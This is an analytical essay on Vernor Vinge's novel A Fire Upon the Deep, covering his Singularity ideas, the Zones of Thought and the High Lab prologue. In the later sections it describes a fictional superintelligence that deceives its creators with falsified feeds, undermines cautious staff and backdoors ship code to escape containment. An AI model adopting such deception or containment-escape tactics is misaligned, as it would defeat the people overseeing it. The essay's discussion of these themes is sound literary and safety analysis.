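# The Zones of Thought in Vernor Vinge's A Fire Upon the Deep: writing around superintelligence

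## Why Vinge could not write directly about superhuman minds

*A Fire Upon the Deep* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Vernor Vinge (1944–2024). Tor Books published it in April 1992, and it shared the 1993 Hugo Award for best novel with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*. The story is set many thousands of years in the future, in a galaxy that humans share with countless other species and a few minds so superior that the other characters treat them much like gods. The book is best known for its Zones of Thought, four regions of the galaxy where physics limits intelligence to different degrees. Vinge invented the Zones because he believed that no human author could write from the inside about a mind far above the human, and that such minds were coming soon.

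Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist by training. His 1971 doctoral thesis was on conformal maps, functions that preserve angles locally but not necessarily lengths, according to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024). SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* says he then taught at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time. He wrote mostly "hard" science fiction, which tries to stay consistent with known science and extrapolate from it. When Jayme Lynn Blaschke interviewed him in 2003, he declined to claim that mathematics gave him any special authority on superhuman minds. But he had long practice at extrapolating technology into stories, and through that work he ran into the difficulty of writing about such minds.

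A plot consists largely of decisions, and to write a decision the author has to work out what the character would do. With a human character, the author can think the situation through in the character's place. He can't do this for a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every kind of thinking, because its thinking is by definition beyond him. The problem also affects the ordinary characters, because once such minds exist, they make the inventions and steer events, and everyone's fate depends on choices the author cannot work out. Vinge told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that the creative impetus would no longer come from us, and so what followed would be in some sense unknowable. The passage is reprinted under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction.

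This is a stronger claim than that the future is hard to predict. In Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, an interview from around 2011, he illustrated the difference by comparing Mark Twain with a goldfish. Twain could not have foreseen the twenty-first century, but if a time machine brought him here, he would understand it within a day or two and probably enjoy it. Nobody could explain the same world to a goldfish. People could understand the unexpected consequences of earlier inventions once they happened, but Vinge thought that after superintelligence humans would be in the goldfish's position. This limits readers as well as authors. As he told Blaschke, "the present-day audience and I are not post-human", so even an author who somehow got the details right would have nobody to sell them to.

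In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would produce a single human insight. A novelist can easily imitate weak superhumanity by spending a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, but this method does not work for strong superhumanity. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence rested on the weak model, and he thought the strong one was a better guide to the future.

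Vinge did think people could say some general things about such minds. In the same essay he guessed that they would communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech, that pieces of a self might be copied and merged, and that a self might grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. But a novelist has to describe what particular minds do. Vinge's nearest counterexample was Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which follows events from the 2010s into the 2070s. He called it probably the most courageous attempt of its kind, but told Lightspeed that by the novel's last decade Stross himself had stopped claiming that the real thing would look like his description. A friend of Vinge's in robotics objected that the new world would be perfectly intelligible to anyone whose own intelligence rose along with it, and said he intended to be one of those people. Vinge accepted this, but it doesn't help a novelist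 who has to write the book now.

### From "Bookworm, Run!" to the opaque wall

Vinge ran into the problem as a teenager. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with computer-enhanced intelligence, which the magazine *Analog* published in March 1966. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalled that he had originally planned a story about a human whose intelligence a machine would amplify, with chimpanzees as the trial run. When he described the plot to his younger sister, she told him that apart from the chimpanzee it sounded pretty dull. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story first. It had an obvious ending, and he expected that once it had made him famous he could write "the important story, the one with a human hero".

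That story never reached print. According to the blog essay *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), Vinge later tried to sell a story about a superintelligent human to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, who returned it with the note: "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's own introduction confirms that he planned a human story, that he put it off on his sister's verdict, and that Campbell liked the chimpanzee. But the blog says Vinge put off an early story, while Vinge describes only a plot. The wording of the refusal comes from the blog, as does the reason usually given for it, that humans lack the mental equipment to understand a superhuman character. Campbell gives no reason in the note as quoted.

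Still, the reason fits what Vinge came to think. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* quotes him looking back on "Bookworm, Run!" some forty years later. He described having tried a simple extrapolation of technology and "found myself precipitated over an abyss". He added that writers face the same abyss whenever they consider creating intelligences greater than their own. The chimpanzee let him avoid it because an amplified chimpanzee starts out much less intelligent than its author and can improve a great deal before passing him, whereas an amplified human starts as the author's equal and is beyond his understanding almost at once.

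Vinge named the idea twenty years after the story. In 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, he first used the word "Singularity" for the point at which superhuman minds make the future unforeseeable to humans. He was thinking of a black hole, which lets very little information out. He acknowledged that the idea had older roots. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled John von Neumann speaking in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann still meant ordinary technical progress. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Besides the word, Vinge added a focus on how this would affect anyone trying to foresee what came after it.

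Vinge put the idea into print in January 1983, in a one-page opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he called it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The piece now has a reputation as a prophecy about AI. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), names it as the true origin of today's warnings that AI could cause human extinction. That seems exaggerated. In the lines Klainerman quotes, Vinge predicts that the world will pass beyond human understanding, not that everyone will die, and he did not list extinction among the possible outcomes until his 1993 essay. Immediately after those lines, Vinge wrote that the singularity already "haunts a number of science-fiction writers", because it makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. A writer who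 wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later he gave the fullest statement of the problem in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March 1993. The paper, which NASA printed in the proceedings, is mostly about how superhuman intelligence might arise and whether people could prevent or confine it. It also gives Vinge's view that writers of hard science fiction noticed the problem first, because they try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. They felt "an opaque wall across the future". Earlier authors could set their strangest fantasies millions of years ahead, as Olaf Stapledon had done in the 1930s, but careful extrapolation now reached the unknowable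 much sooner. Vinge wrote that galactic empires might once have seemed the natural territory of beings beyond the human, and that now even interplanetary ones were.

Vinge took the wall so seriously as a working writer because he thought it was close. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. A wall ten thousand years away would have left room for stories about starships, but one a few decades away blocked nearly everything he wanted to write, since he wanted to write on Stapledon's scale. He put the complaint most plainly to Blaschke, saying that the two things he most enjoyed, hard science fiction and stories of grand sweep, had collided.

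An author could get around the problem by arranging a catastrophe, as Vinge had suggested in *Omni*, and his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* strands its characters after something that looks very like the Singularity. For *A Fire Upon the Deep* he wanted starships, galactic civilisations and superintelligences in the same book, so he used the Zones, which he described to Blaschke as "a very tunable restriction on progress".

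### The story

At the centre of the novel's galaxy are the Unthinking Depths, where hardly any intelligence is possible. Around them lies the Slow Zone, which contains Earth, and then the Beyond, where AI and faster-than-light travel work. The outermost zone is the Transcend, home to superintelligent beings that everyone else calls Powers. Researchers from Straumli Realm, a human civilisation high in the Beyond, go a little way into the Transcend to open an ancient data archive. At their base there, the High Lab, they awaken the Blight, a Power that preys on lesser minds. When they realise what is happening, they try to escape in two ships, and the Blight destroys one. The other gets away with a single family awake, many of the lab's children in frozen sleep, and Countermeasure, a weapon from the same archive. It lands on a planet at the bottom of the Beyond inhabited by the Tines, doglike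 animals with roughly medieval technology. Each Tine person is a pack of several bodies that think together. Tines kill the parents, and the children Jefri and Johanna end up in the hands of two rival Tine states.

The Blight meanwhile takes over Straumli Realm and begins to spread. Ravna Bergsndot is the only human working at Relay, a hub of the Net, the message network that connects the civilisations of the Beyond. A Power called Old One comes to Relay for information about the Blight and has a man, Pham Nuwen, assembled from the wreckage of an old spaceship to act as its agent. The Blight attacks Relay and kills Old One, which loads part of itself into Pham as it dies. Ravna and Pham escape with two Skroderiders, plantlike alien traders, and set out for the Tines' world to reach the children and whatever their ship carries. On the way they learn that the Blight can take control of any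 Skroderider. Three fleets, including the Blight's, follow them. Pham finally sets off Countermeasure, which pushes the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light years. The shift destroys the Blight but also wrecks thousands of civilisations and kills trillions. Pham dies, and the surviving humans are stranded on the Tines' world.

Humans, Tines and Skroderiders, characters whose thinking Vinge could imagine, make almost all the choices the reader follows from moment to moment. The Powers start the plot and, through Countermeasure, end it.

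### The annotated edition

There is unusually good evidence for how Vinge wrote around superhuman minds, because he left comments in his manuscript, as programmers do in code. From 1979, he began each comment line with a caret (^) to show that it should not normally be printed. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge estimated that comments made up about a quarter of this manuscript. He tagged them by purpose, with codes for story problems, solutions, possible inconsistencies and rejected ideas, and used a text-search program to jump between tags. Some comments are from friends who read the drafts, marked with their initials, and in many others Vinge argues with himself.

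He removed all of this before the text went to Tor. In April 1993, Brad Templeton suggested including the comments on a CD-ROM of that year's Hugo and Nebula nominees that his company, ClariNet, was producing. The disc came out the same year, with the novel and its notes linked as hypertext. Templeton put the notes at more than 70,000 words, attached to most of the book's paragraphs, according to *Hugo - Nebula Anthology 1993*, the introduction to a later web version.

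Vinge warned readers not to rely too heavily on the notes. He called them "often cryptic, repetitive, and inconsistent", said that nobody had rechecked the arithmetic, and added that later books in the series might contradict them. He also said that readers could be misled by long discussions of problems he later solved, because the passages discussed no longer exist. This affected a large part of the novel, since he abandoned one version of Ravna's half after taking it as far as the fall of Relay. Where a note and the printed novel disagree, the note is therefore good evidence only of something Vinge considered, not of what is true in the story.

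The notes are also hard to date. Many have no date, and a date may cover only part of a note, because Vinge returned to the file repeatedly and answered his own older comments. In 1993, a year after publication, he edited the notes for the CD-ROM to make them easier to follow, and added explanations of his terms and replies to points readers had raised. An undated note that explains the Blight or the Powers especially clearly may therefore be part of his planning, or an explanation he added later for people who had already read the book.

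## The Zones: how place limits intelligence

Vinge had the Zones before he had the plot of *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In his introduction to the notes, he recalled that during the Christmas break of 1987–88 he wrote "The Blabber," a novella set after the novel, and that he had already worked out most of the background by then. In the Zones, how well anything can think depends on where in the galaxy it is, and the limit loosens with distance from the centre. The limit restricts machines far more than brains. It also restricts travel, because a ship can't go faster than light without very good computers.

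The boundaries between the Zones follow the average density of the galaxy's matter, so they depend on height above the disc as well as distance from the centre. Earth, about 26,000 light-years out, lies in the Slow Zone. Relay, the hub where Ravna works, sits 20,000 light-years off the galactic plane, in the middle of the Beyond. From there it has a clear line of sight to thirty per cent of the Beyond, and it carries two per cent of the Net's traffic. Almost everything more than 40,000 light-years from the centre belongs to the Transcend, including the ends of the spiral arms and the dark between the galaxies. The Zones are invisible, and Ravna shakes her head when Pham looks out at the galaxy from her window and asks whether they will ever show.

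| Zone | Minds | Machines | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Hardly any intelligence of any kind | Complex automation fails | Slower than light, and the crew soon can't fly the ship |
| Slow Zone | Human level | Ordinary computers, but no true AI | Slower than light; good ships reach almost a third of light speed |
| Beyond | Human level, edging past it at the very top | AI, better the farther out it runs | Faster than light, from one light-year a day at the bottom to almost fifty an hour near Relay |
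| Transcend | Superintelligence | Devices far more intelligent than anyone below | Faster than light |

### Crossing inward

Conditions change steadily within the Beyond, most clearly in how fast ships can travel. The ultradrive, the novel's faster-than-light engine, moves a ship in many tiny jumps, each of which the ship's computers must calculate first. matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* quotes the passage with the numbers. Ravna's ship leaves Relay at almost fifty light-years an hour. Lower down, it covers a thousandth of a light-year per jump and makes ten jumps a second, or 36 light-years an hour. Longer jumps are possible but would take too long to calculate to be worthwhile. Near the bottom, a fleet makes five jumps a second and travels just over one light-year an hour. Right at the bottom, ships cover only one light-year a day, roughly 1,200 times slower than Ravna's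 ship when it left Relay. In the prologue, Vinge (1992) builds suspense from the same dependence on computers, as a fleeing warship's fate depends on the three seconds it still needs before its first jump.

Many other devices get worse on the way down, including some that don't look like computers. Relay's Docks, a platform a thousand kilometres long, are held up by antigravity fabric that wears out, so Relay has to keep buying replacements from the High Beyond. Visitors from the High Beyond wear headbands that link their minds to computers, and most refuse to give them up even though the links work poorly at Relay. Farther down, force-field spacesuits from the High Beyond fail within weeks. When a reader of the draft, identified as jrf, asked why, Vinge replied that he had assumed the suits relied on small, sophisticated computers for their stability, and that these would gradually get out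 of sync with one another. A reviewer for Slashdot noticed that translation programs also do worse near the Slow Zone, so some of the odder messages on the Net may be bad translations.

The best equipment therefore loses the most. The warship *Ølvira* has the most capable processors that work in its home region of the Beyond. It needs a crew of three, and the pilot can fight a battle alone with AI help. But when it follows an enemy towards the bottom of the Beyond, its processors slow with every light-year, and it ends up five light-years behind a pack of converted freighters, which are clumsy and need crews of dozens but keep working. Pilots who expect to go that low use a "bottom lugger", a ship with modest computers, a ramscoop engine for slower-than-light travel, and equipment for freezing the crew.

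Ravna's ship, the *Out of Band II*, is a bottom lugger, and about two-thirds of the way through the book a shift in the boundary leaves it inside the Slow Zone. The lights stay on and everyone aboard can think as well as before, though Ravna had always pictured the place as dark and torchlit, full of cretins and mechanical calculators. But the ultradrive stops and the computers become noticeably stupid. Searching the ship's library is now hard work, and the ship can no longer translate between natural languages. Voice commands no longer work reliably for anyone who uses slang or sarcasm. When Pham tries to shut down the advanced automation, a couple of programs are "no longer bright enough to understand the quitting commands". He rather enjoys all this, because it reminds him of the ships he used to fly.

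Vinge never fully explains why the Zones impair machines so much more than brains. A likely reason is that intelligent species evolve in the Slow Zone and move outward later, so their brains never needed more than the Slow Zone allows. Engineers in the Beyond build right up to the local limit, so their machines have no margin when the limit tightens. Moving outward therefore improves a species' machines but not its minds, which fits Ravna's remark that people from the Beyond are potentially no more intelligent than people from the Slow Zone.

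The idea of the Zones doesn't explain why nobody in the Slow Zone can build a machine as good as a brain. *A Finite Future* (2011), a review of the novel's prequel, gives the usual reading, that AI is impossible there. But Vinge wrote, in a note he tagged as highly important, that machines equal to humans ought to be possible in the Slow Zone after all. Building one from scratch would be the problem, since the computing would take longer than civilisations there normally last. In June 1991 he added that he didn't know how serious the problem with his premise was. It seems fairly serious. A brain is a physical system, and if it can think under the local physics, it is hard to see why a machine that works in the same way couldn't.

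### Moving boundaries

The boundaries between the Zones move slowly inward over billions of years as the galaxy ages. Lorrey (1997), in *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending*, passed on another reader's figure of 710 metres a second, or about 2,000 light-years every billion years. The boundaries also move on shorter timescales. At any moment, about a billionth of the boundary between the Slow Zone and the Beyond is in a storm, where it may move in or out by a light-year in a decade. Perhaps once in a hundred thousand years, somewhere in the galaxy, part of it surges sideways faster than light. The largest reliably recorded surges reached thirty light-years high. The one that catches the *Out of Band II* reaches at least two hundred, and the end of the book reveals that it was deliberate.

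Vinge isn't entirely consistent about how fast the surface moves. Ravna says it takes a thousand years to move a light-year "even in a storm", but a few pages later the narrator says an ordinary storm moves it that far in a decade. With either figure, a ship near the bottom can lose its drive even if it stays on course, and a world near the boundary can lose contact with the rest of the Beyond.

### Pham Nuwen's voyage into the Depths

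Early in the novel, Pham tells Ravna what happens much closer to the galactic core. He had been a trader with the Qeng Ho, a culture of several hundred ships that had lasted almost three thousand years in the Slow Zone without learning that the Zones exist. Its crews spent decades frozen between ports. Pham had made and lost several fortunes before he signed on as a programmer with a captain who owned twenty ships and wanted to find out whether any really advanced civilisation existed.

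The captain reasoned that the oldest races must live towards the galactic core, where the stars are close together and black holes provide plenty of energy. The reasoning was sensible, but it led the expedition in exactly the wrong direction. They travelled for a thousand years and got 250 light-years closer to the core. The Qeng Ho already lived closer than Earth to the inner edge of the Slow Zone, but it was still bad luck to meet the Depths so soon.

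The other ships stopped answering one after another, some without warning and others after signs of computer failure or gross incompetence. The survivors guessed that some component common to all the ships was failing. They slowed down and found a star with a barely habitable planet. Pham says that by then they must have been "staggering around at about IQ 60". He remembers fiddling with the life support and thinks this probably killed them. Long afterwards, the company that runs Relay revived him from the wreck. Vinge later makes Pham doubt these memories, and confirms them only at the end.

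The crew needed good judgement to notice that their judgement was failing. They still found a pattern, but they blamed the equipment, because they knew equipment could fail and had no reason to think a region of space could make them stupid. This also helps explain how the Qeng Ho could trade for three thousand years without discovering the Zones. Any expedition that went far enough inward to find the evidence would be unable to understand it or bring it home. Going outward would have worked better, but the Beyond was thousands of years away at a third of the speed of light.

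### What the Zones do for the story

The rule lets Vinge write about the far future, because no civilisation in the Beyond can produce a superintelligence. A species there advances as far as local physics allows within a few thousand years. It can then stay as it is, decline, or move out to the Transcend. The Net has existed for billions of years, but nearly everyone on it is about as intelligent as a human, because those who become much more intelligent have left. *A Fire Upon the Deep* can therefore have merchants, refugees and fleet commanders whose decisions matter and whose reasoning a reader can follow.

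But the Powers are still there, and Vinge has to explain why they haven't taken over everything else. Ravna gives Pham the reason by comparing the Zones to an ocean. She asks how long a fish would have to study before it understood human motives. People in the Beyond and below, she says, are creatures of the deep sea, and the Powers live at the surface. The Powers sometimes fish, and sometimes they poison the upper levels with things nobody below understands, but they can't effectively reach the bottom. She calls the Zones "a natural protection" and says that without them human-level intelligence would probably not exist.

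A Power has trouble acting in the lower Zones because whatever it sends there has to work under local conditions. This limits even what it can buy. When Old One starts using up Relay's capacity, it can outbid any customer from the Middle Beyond. But Ravna's boss expects his telecommunications company to outlast Old One by many years, and nothing Old One could pay with would stay good for that long. He would rather keep his ordinary customers, so Old One doesn't automatically win the dispute, even though it is a superintelligence.

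The protection also leaves room for new species. Sullivan, in *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending*, a message from the same discussion as Lorrey's, pointed out that new species won't evolve in the Beyond because it is already overrun. He compared the Slow Zone to methane pools set aside on Earth so that new forms of life, which now have no chance to start, could do so. In his reading, the Zones work like a nature reserve that protects developing species, including humans.

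Yet the people of the Beyond don't leave the Powers alone. Ravna tells Pham that things drift down from the surface of her ocean. Antigravity fabric and what she calls sapient devices still work lower down, but they can only be made at the top, in factories that are themselves close to sentient. They are the greatest physical wealth in the Beyond, and getting them is extremely dangerous. Civilisations are also drawn outward, because better computers work farther out and the side with better computers wins almost any war or trade contest. Pham immediately sees that the fish near the surface are "risking everything for a piece of godhood". So although the Zones keep people safe, they also give them a reason to set up a laboratory in the Transcend.

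### How little physics there is

Vinge says almost nothing about what causes the Zones. Beside Pham's story, he reminded himself to clean up the astrophysics and asked whether he had made it plausible that faster-than-light travel and intelligence both depend on the Zones. "Not really, so far," jrf answered. Many chapters later, a passage about calculating each jump shows that the drive needs fast computers, which explains why a limit on computing also limits speed. But nothing explains why computing should depend on distance from the galactic centre. The characters don't know either, and they disagree about whether the Zones are natural or somebody made them.

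One reader, matt.sh, complains that the Zones are "never actually explained" and suggests that the speed of light might vary from place to place, or that some hidden signal gets around it faster in the outer Zones. He admits the second idea doesn't explain why brains stop working in the Depths.

Pearlmutter (1997), in a newsgroup message titled *Re: Fire on the Deep, zones?*, gave a more ingenious answer, that each Zone makes a different class of computing problem practical. Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. For the class called P, the work grows like a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube, so computers can usually handle large cases. Nobody has a method that good for the problems called NP-hard. In Pearlmutter's scheme, computers in the Depths can handle only a class much smaller than P, while those in the Slow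 Zone can handle P. In the Beyond, more and more NP-hard problems become practical with distance outward, and in the Transcend, computers can solve even problems that no ordinary computer ever could. He thought Vinge, who taught computer science, was making a joke by building a cosmology out of its theory.

Pearlmutter's best evidence is the cargo of the *Out of Band II*, which includes part of a one-time pad, a string of random data as long as the messages it will encode. Nobody can break such a code by computing, but someone has to ship the pad physically, and in the novel pads are among the most valuable cargo. Traders could avoid shipping them by using public-key encryption such as RSA, which relies on multiplying two large numbers being much easier than recovering them from the product. If computers in the Beyond were merely faster, RSA would be safer there, because a slightly longer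 key adds little work for the sender and a great deal for the code-breaker. Since the traders still ship pads, Pearlmutter concluded that code-breakers in the Beyond must be able to solve a different kind of problem.

There is at least one other explanation, although Pearlmutter wrote that "there can be only one". Nobody has proved that recovering the two numbers is hard. Mathematicians in the Beyond have had billions of years to look for a quick method, and if they found one, it would break RSA in every Zone without any change in physics. Pearlmutter's theory also explains the effect on brains poorly. A complexity class describes how the work grows as problems get larger, but Pham's crew fell to IQ 60 with the same brains and the same controls as before, so something had to interfere with how those brains handled familiar tasks.

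The missing physics does little harm to the plot, because Vinge put his effort into the consequences of the rule. In one note he calculated that a fleet covering the 1,389 light-years between two star systems in 150 hours would average 9.26 light-years an hour, which he judged to be about the most he could plausibly allow at that depth. This care lets readers use the rule to guess, usually correctly, which ship will fall behind and which cargo will stop working. The missing physics matters more to anyone who takes the Zones as an idea about minds. The novel's human characters stay important because brains keep working where AI fails, but Vinge simply decided that this would be so, and he wrote in a note that he wasn't sure it made sense.

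Another note beside Pham's story is a reminder to mention that something like the Zones had already appeared in fiction. The note doesn't include a title, but the closest precursor is *Brain Wave*, a 1954 novel by the American writer Poul Anderson. In it, the Earth has spent millions of years inside a field that slows nerve impulses. When the planet drifts out of the field, every human and animal becomes several times more intelligent within weeks. Later, the crew of an early starship fly back into the field and can no longer run their ship, much like Pham's crew in the Depths. Vinge knew Anderson's work and dedicated the prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky*, to him, so a direct influence is likely, though not proven.

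Anderson explains more than Vinge does. His field acts on nerve cells in a definite way, and human brains are so good because they evolved to work in spite of it. But he removes the limit at the start of the book, so he has to write about superhuman people from then on. They talk in a clipped, allusive way, and he fills in the meaning for the reader, but their jealousies and marriages remain quite ordinary. In Vinge's galaxy the limit stays in place, and anyone who wants to escape it must travel to the Transcend.

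## The High Lab: how the Blight is awakened

The researchers from Straumli Realm travel just past the edge of the Beyond. In the prologue, Vinge (1992) puts their archive on the only planet of a dim red star, in a black room beneath a system of tunnels. Everything on the surface has crumbled to dust, but the data is intact after perhaps five billion years without contact with any network.

The people who come to open the archive are "archaeologist programmers". Software in the novel can be millions of years old, so digging it up and working out what it does is a profession. The programmers bring their families and start schools. They expect to stay one to five years, write their own protocols for reading the archive, skim the top of it, learn a secret or two that will make Straumli Realm rich, and then sell the archive's location. They might also link the archive to the Net, but that seems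 riskier, since some Power could seize what they have found. They joke about the curse of the mummy's tomb, a phrase Vinge considered as a title for the prologue.

This is a fairly cautious plan. The archive is only stored data, with no machinery of its own, and they intend to read it with computers they brought from home and know to be clean. They get into trouble because they go beyond reading it.

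### From reading to building

The archive contains recipes for machines and programs that open up more of the archive. The staff follow some of them and get a local network faster than anything on Straum. They add nodes, modify them according to further recipes, and use translation keys to get from each level of the archive to the next. After about a year, the computers from home are only front ends to machines the staff built from the recipes. The staff had counted on their own equipment to keep them safe, and they gradually lost that protection without deciding to give it up.

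The staff have also cut themselves off. No supply ship has landed for six months, and the only ships on the landing field are an armed frigate and an empty container ship. The staff consider this a safety precaution, but they got the idea from the archive, and Vinge calls it "a ruse to enable the Trap". The bad advice is clever because a careful team might well have kept visitors away anyway. The isolation also prevents anyone outside from seeing what is happening at the Lab.

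By now the network "had transcended", almost without the staff realising. It runs processes far beyond human ability, most of which aren't conscious and don't need to be. But a few weeks earlier the archaeologists started what the prologue calls ego-level programs, and two of the minds in the network are copies of Sjana and Arne Olsndot, staff members and the parents of Jefri and Johanna. The copies talk to each other over a link with hardly more bandwidth than human speech. The low bandwidth keeps them separate individuals and helps them escape the "overness", the much larger mind that is forming around them and will become the Blight.

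Unlike the staff, the two copies know that the Blight is three days old and that, until it is ready, it will feed the humans lies through every camera and in every message from home. The copies also know that they shouldn't exist, because a mind so far above them ought to have found them long ago. The more hopeful copy thinks that the Blight must be missing things, and that the staff have probably also dug up something else (Countermeasure), either a second evil or an antidote.

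The real Sjana and Arne are suspicious too. They go down an abandoned, airless tunnel and press their helmets together to talk, presumably because they no longer trust the radio. The copies can see them and assume the Blight can hear every word, if only through the dust at their feet.

### The escape

In his introduction to the notes, Vinge says he set the Blight's birth at midnight on 23 June 15988 purely so he could track the plot with calendar software. The prologue has no dates, but it gives durations for most of the steps, and these get shorter very quickly.

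| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| About five billion years earlier | The archive drops out of the networks |
| About a year | The staff build up the new network from recipes |
| A few weeks | Copies of Sjana and Arne run on the network |
| Three days after the Blight's birth | The copies decide to act against it |
| A hundred hours before discovery | A data container goes aboard the frigate |
| The last hour | The Blight prepares to spread to other stars |
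| Ten seconds | The Blight changes more than a human civilisation does in ten thousand years |
| Three seconds | The frigate gets ready for its first jump |
| Under five milliseconds | The Blight's agents try to stop the jump |

In the last days, the staff freeze their children and load them onto the container ship. Their planning software lists this as "Preparations for departure". They also refit the frigate and try to hide the work with lies that the Blight easily sees through. The Blight lets them carry on because it still has some use for them and finds them amusing. The two ships take off with almost half the people at the Lab.

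The Blight has recovered all its old powers but is preoccupied with the recipes, which seem to be missing something. Age explains only part of the damage. Meanwhile, a paranoid lower level of its mind searches the staff's databases, which wastes thousands of microseconds because the staff's oldest network is limited to the speed of light. The search finds an inventory entry for one quantum data container, loaded onto the frigate a hundred hours before.

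The Blight abandons its plan for an orderly expansion. It no longer needs the people still at the Lab, who have a moment of horror at their displays. It spends several seconds rebuilding itself and then turns to the frigate, which has left the slower ship behind and needs three more seconds to jump.

The Blight's only weapon on the ground is a communications laser, too weak at that range to melt steel. It points the laser at the frigate's receiver. The crew don't answer, because they know that any communication would let the Blight in, and they have shut down most of the thousands of sensors on the hull. But they can't shut down the one that reports critical changes in part of the ultradrive, because the jump will fail if the ship's computer ignores it. The laser sets off this sensor and causes an interrupt, a signal that makes a computer stop its current task and run a short program called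 a handler. The Blight had already used the ground equipment it controlled to plant a back door in the ship's code, so the handler now reads further instructions from the laser light, which brings the Blight's agents aboard.

The agents arrive too late to stop the jump. The drive is already committed, and a mechanical discharge that no software can prevent will follow within five milliseconds. Because the agents have shut down the automatic controls, the jump destroys the ship. The Blight can't help them because the frigate is nearly a light-second away, so a signal takes almost a second to reach the ship, and the Blight has to wait almost another second to see the result.

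In *A Fire Upon The Deep — Retrospective and E-book*, the computer scientist John Regehr (2011) said this attack had stuck in his head since he first read the novel. He wrote that "apparently all bets are off" when Satan is putting back doors in your critical code. He thought Vinge's ideas about computer security deserved to outlast his ideas about the Singularity, which Regehr believed played no role in the novel. That last claim is hard to accept, because the Blight outdoes ten thousand years of civilisation in ten seconds. But he is right that the attack works as a security problem. The crew took good precautions in flight, but these failed because the enemy had compromised the ship before takeoff.

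While the Blight watches the frigate burn, the container ship jumps and disappears. The Blight hardly notices because it thinks a few escaped humans don't matter, but the ship is carrying Countermeasure. matt.sh reads the frigate as a deliberate decoy, which is well supported. The copies had agreed on "a plan, a deception", and Vinge wrote in a note from June 1991 that the Blight must have realised later, offstage, that it "had been gulled". Nobody in the prologue says who put the container on the frigate, or whether the adults who died there knew they were bait. Sjana and Arne apparently didn't expect the frigate to be destroyed, since their daughter says in the first chapter, reprinted in Vinge's *A Fire Upon The Deep* (2011), that they had planned to meet it in space and pick up the adults.

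### Pham's question

In Chapter 8, about a month after Straum's fall, Pham asks why the researchers couldn't have run their tests far from home and stopped at the first sign of trouble. He and Ravna are in a traders' bar at Relay with two Skroderiders, Blueshell and his mate Greenstalk. Nobody trusts the Skroderiders' cargo now because they stopped at Straum after the Blight took over there.

Pham says he has "played with bugged software and strange weapons" and knows they can kill. But he argues that the Straumers had put their lab far away, were probably repeating something others had tried before, and could have stopped whenever the work deviated from the records. "So how could they screw up so bad?" he asks. Ravna thinks anyone in the Beyond should know the answer, but she lets Blueshell explain because Pham may listen more readily to an alien than to another lecture from her.

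Blueshell starts with the archives. The big ones go back millions of years and have been maintained by hundreds of races, most of which are now extinct or have become Powers. They are too large to copy, and they have indexes layered on indexes. They hold important secrets along with lies and traps. Ravna thinks of the races that followed bad advice from the Net and ended up with jammed networks, planets knee-deep in self-copying goo, or populations left brainless by badly programmed immune systems.

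Pham, still sceptical, says to "just test the stuff at a safe remove" and be ready for local disasters. Blueshell agrees that this is good enough in the Middle or Low Beyond, however sophisticated the threat. But in the Transcend, equipment can be much more intelligent than the people who build it. Countless recipes exist for using the Transcend safely, and people can examine them effectively only there. Once running on the machines they describe, "the recipes themselves become sentient".

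This undermines both of Pham's safeguards. Distance protects people from an explosion, but a superintelligence can travel or send messages. Straum fell even though it was more than a hundred light-years from the High Lab. Stopping when the results deviate from the records works only if the records are accurate and the staff can see the real results. At the Lab, the records presumably came from the archive, and by the end the cameras showed whatever the Blight wanted. A test realistic enough to reveal the danger would also create it. In his 1993 essay, Vinge also doubted that people could keep a real superhuman machine confined.

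Blueshell hasn't explained why the staff didn't stop while their machines were still no more intelligent than they were. Ravna explains this after Pham asks how the Straumers could fall for something that everyone seems to know about. She doesn't know the details and is guessing from a hundred similar cases. The staff would have more or less understood each step of the recipe, and they could have seen where the machines were due to take off. The first steps would give them better computers and programs than the Beyond could offer, and these would seem to behave well. Pham adds that even in the Slow Zone, "a big program can be full of surprises."

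As the programs approached human complexity, the staff would try to isolate them. If the devices were designed cleverly enough, they could still leak onto the local network and distort the information there. Ravna says the Straumers wouldn't have had a chance from then on. The most cautious staff would be framed as incompetent. The network would report threats that didn't exist, and the staff would rush to build more sophisticated devices with fewer safeguards. She thinks the Blight may have killed or rewritten everyone before it became superhuman.

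The prologue supports Ravna's guess about false information, though she was too pessimistic about the staff. Many of them were still alive and thinking for themselves seconds before the Blight's expansion. Johanna remembers that towards the end some people at the Lab were "not quite the same", so the Blight may have rewritten some of them. The prologue never shows anyone framing the cautious staff or inventing emergencies. Ravna infers that part, but it explains how a team with sensible people in it could keep making things worse, since nobody had to persuade the cautious staff if their colleagues stopped listening to them.

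In his notes on the scene, Vinge worried that it was "Too talky" and that he ought to show these things. One of his readers agreed but saw little way around it. In another note, Vinge wondered whether to shorten Ravna's account because it overlapped with the prologue.

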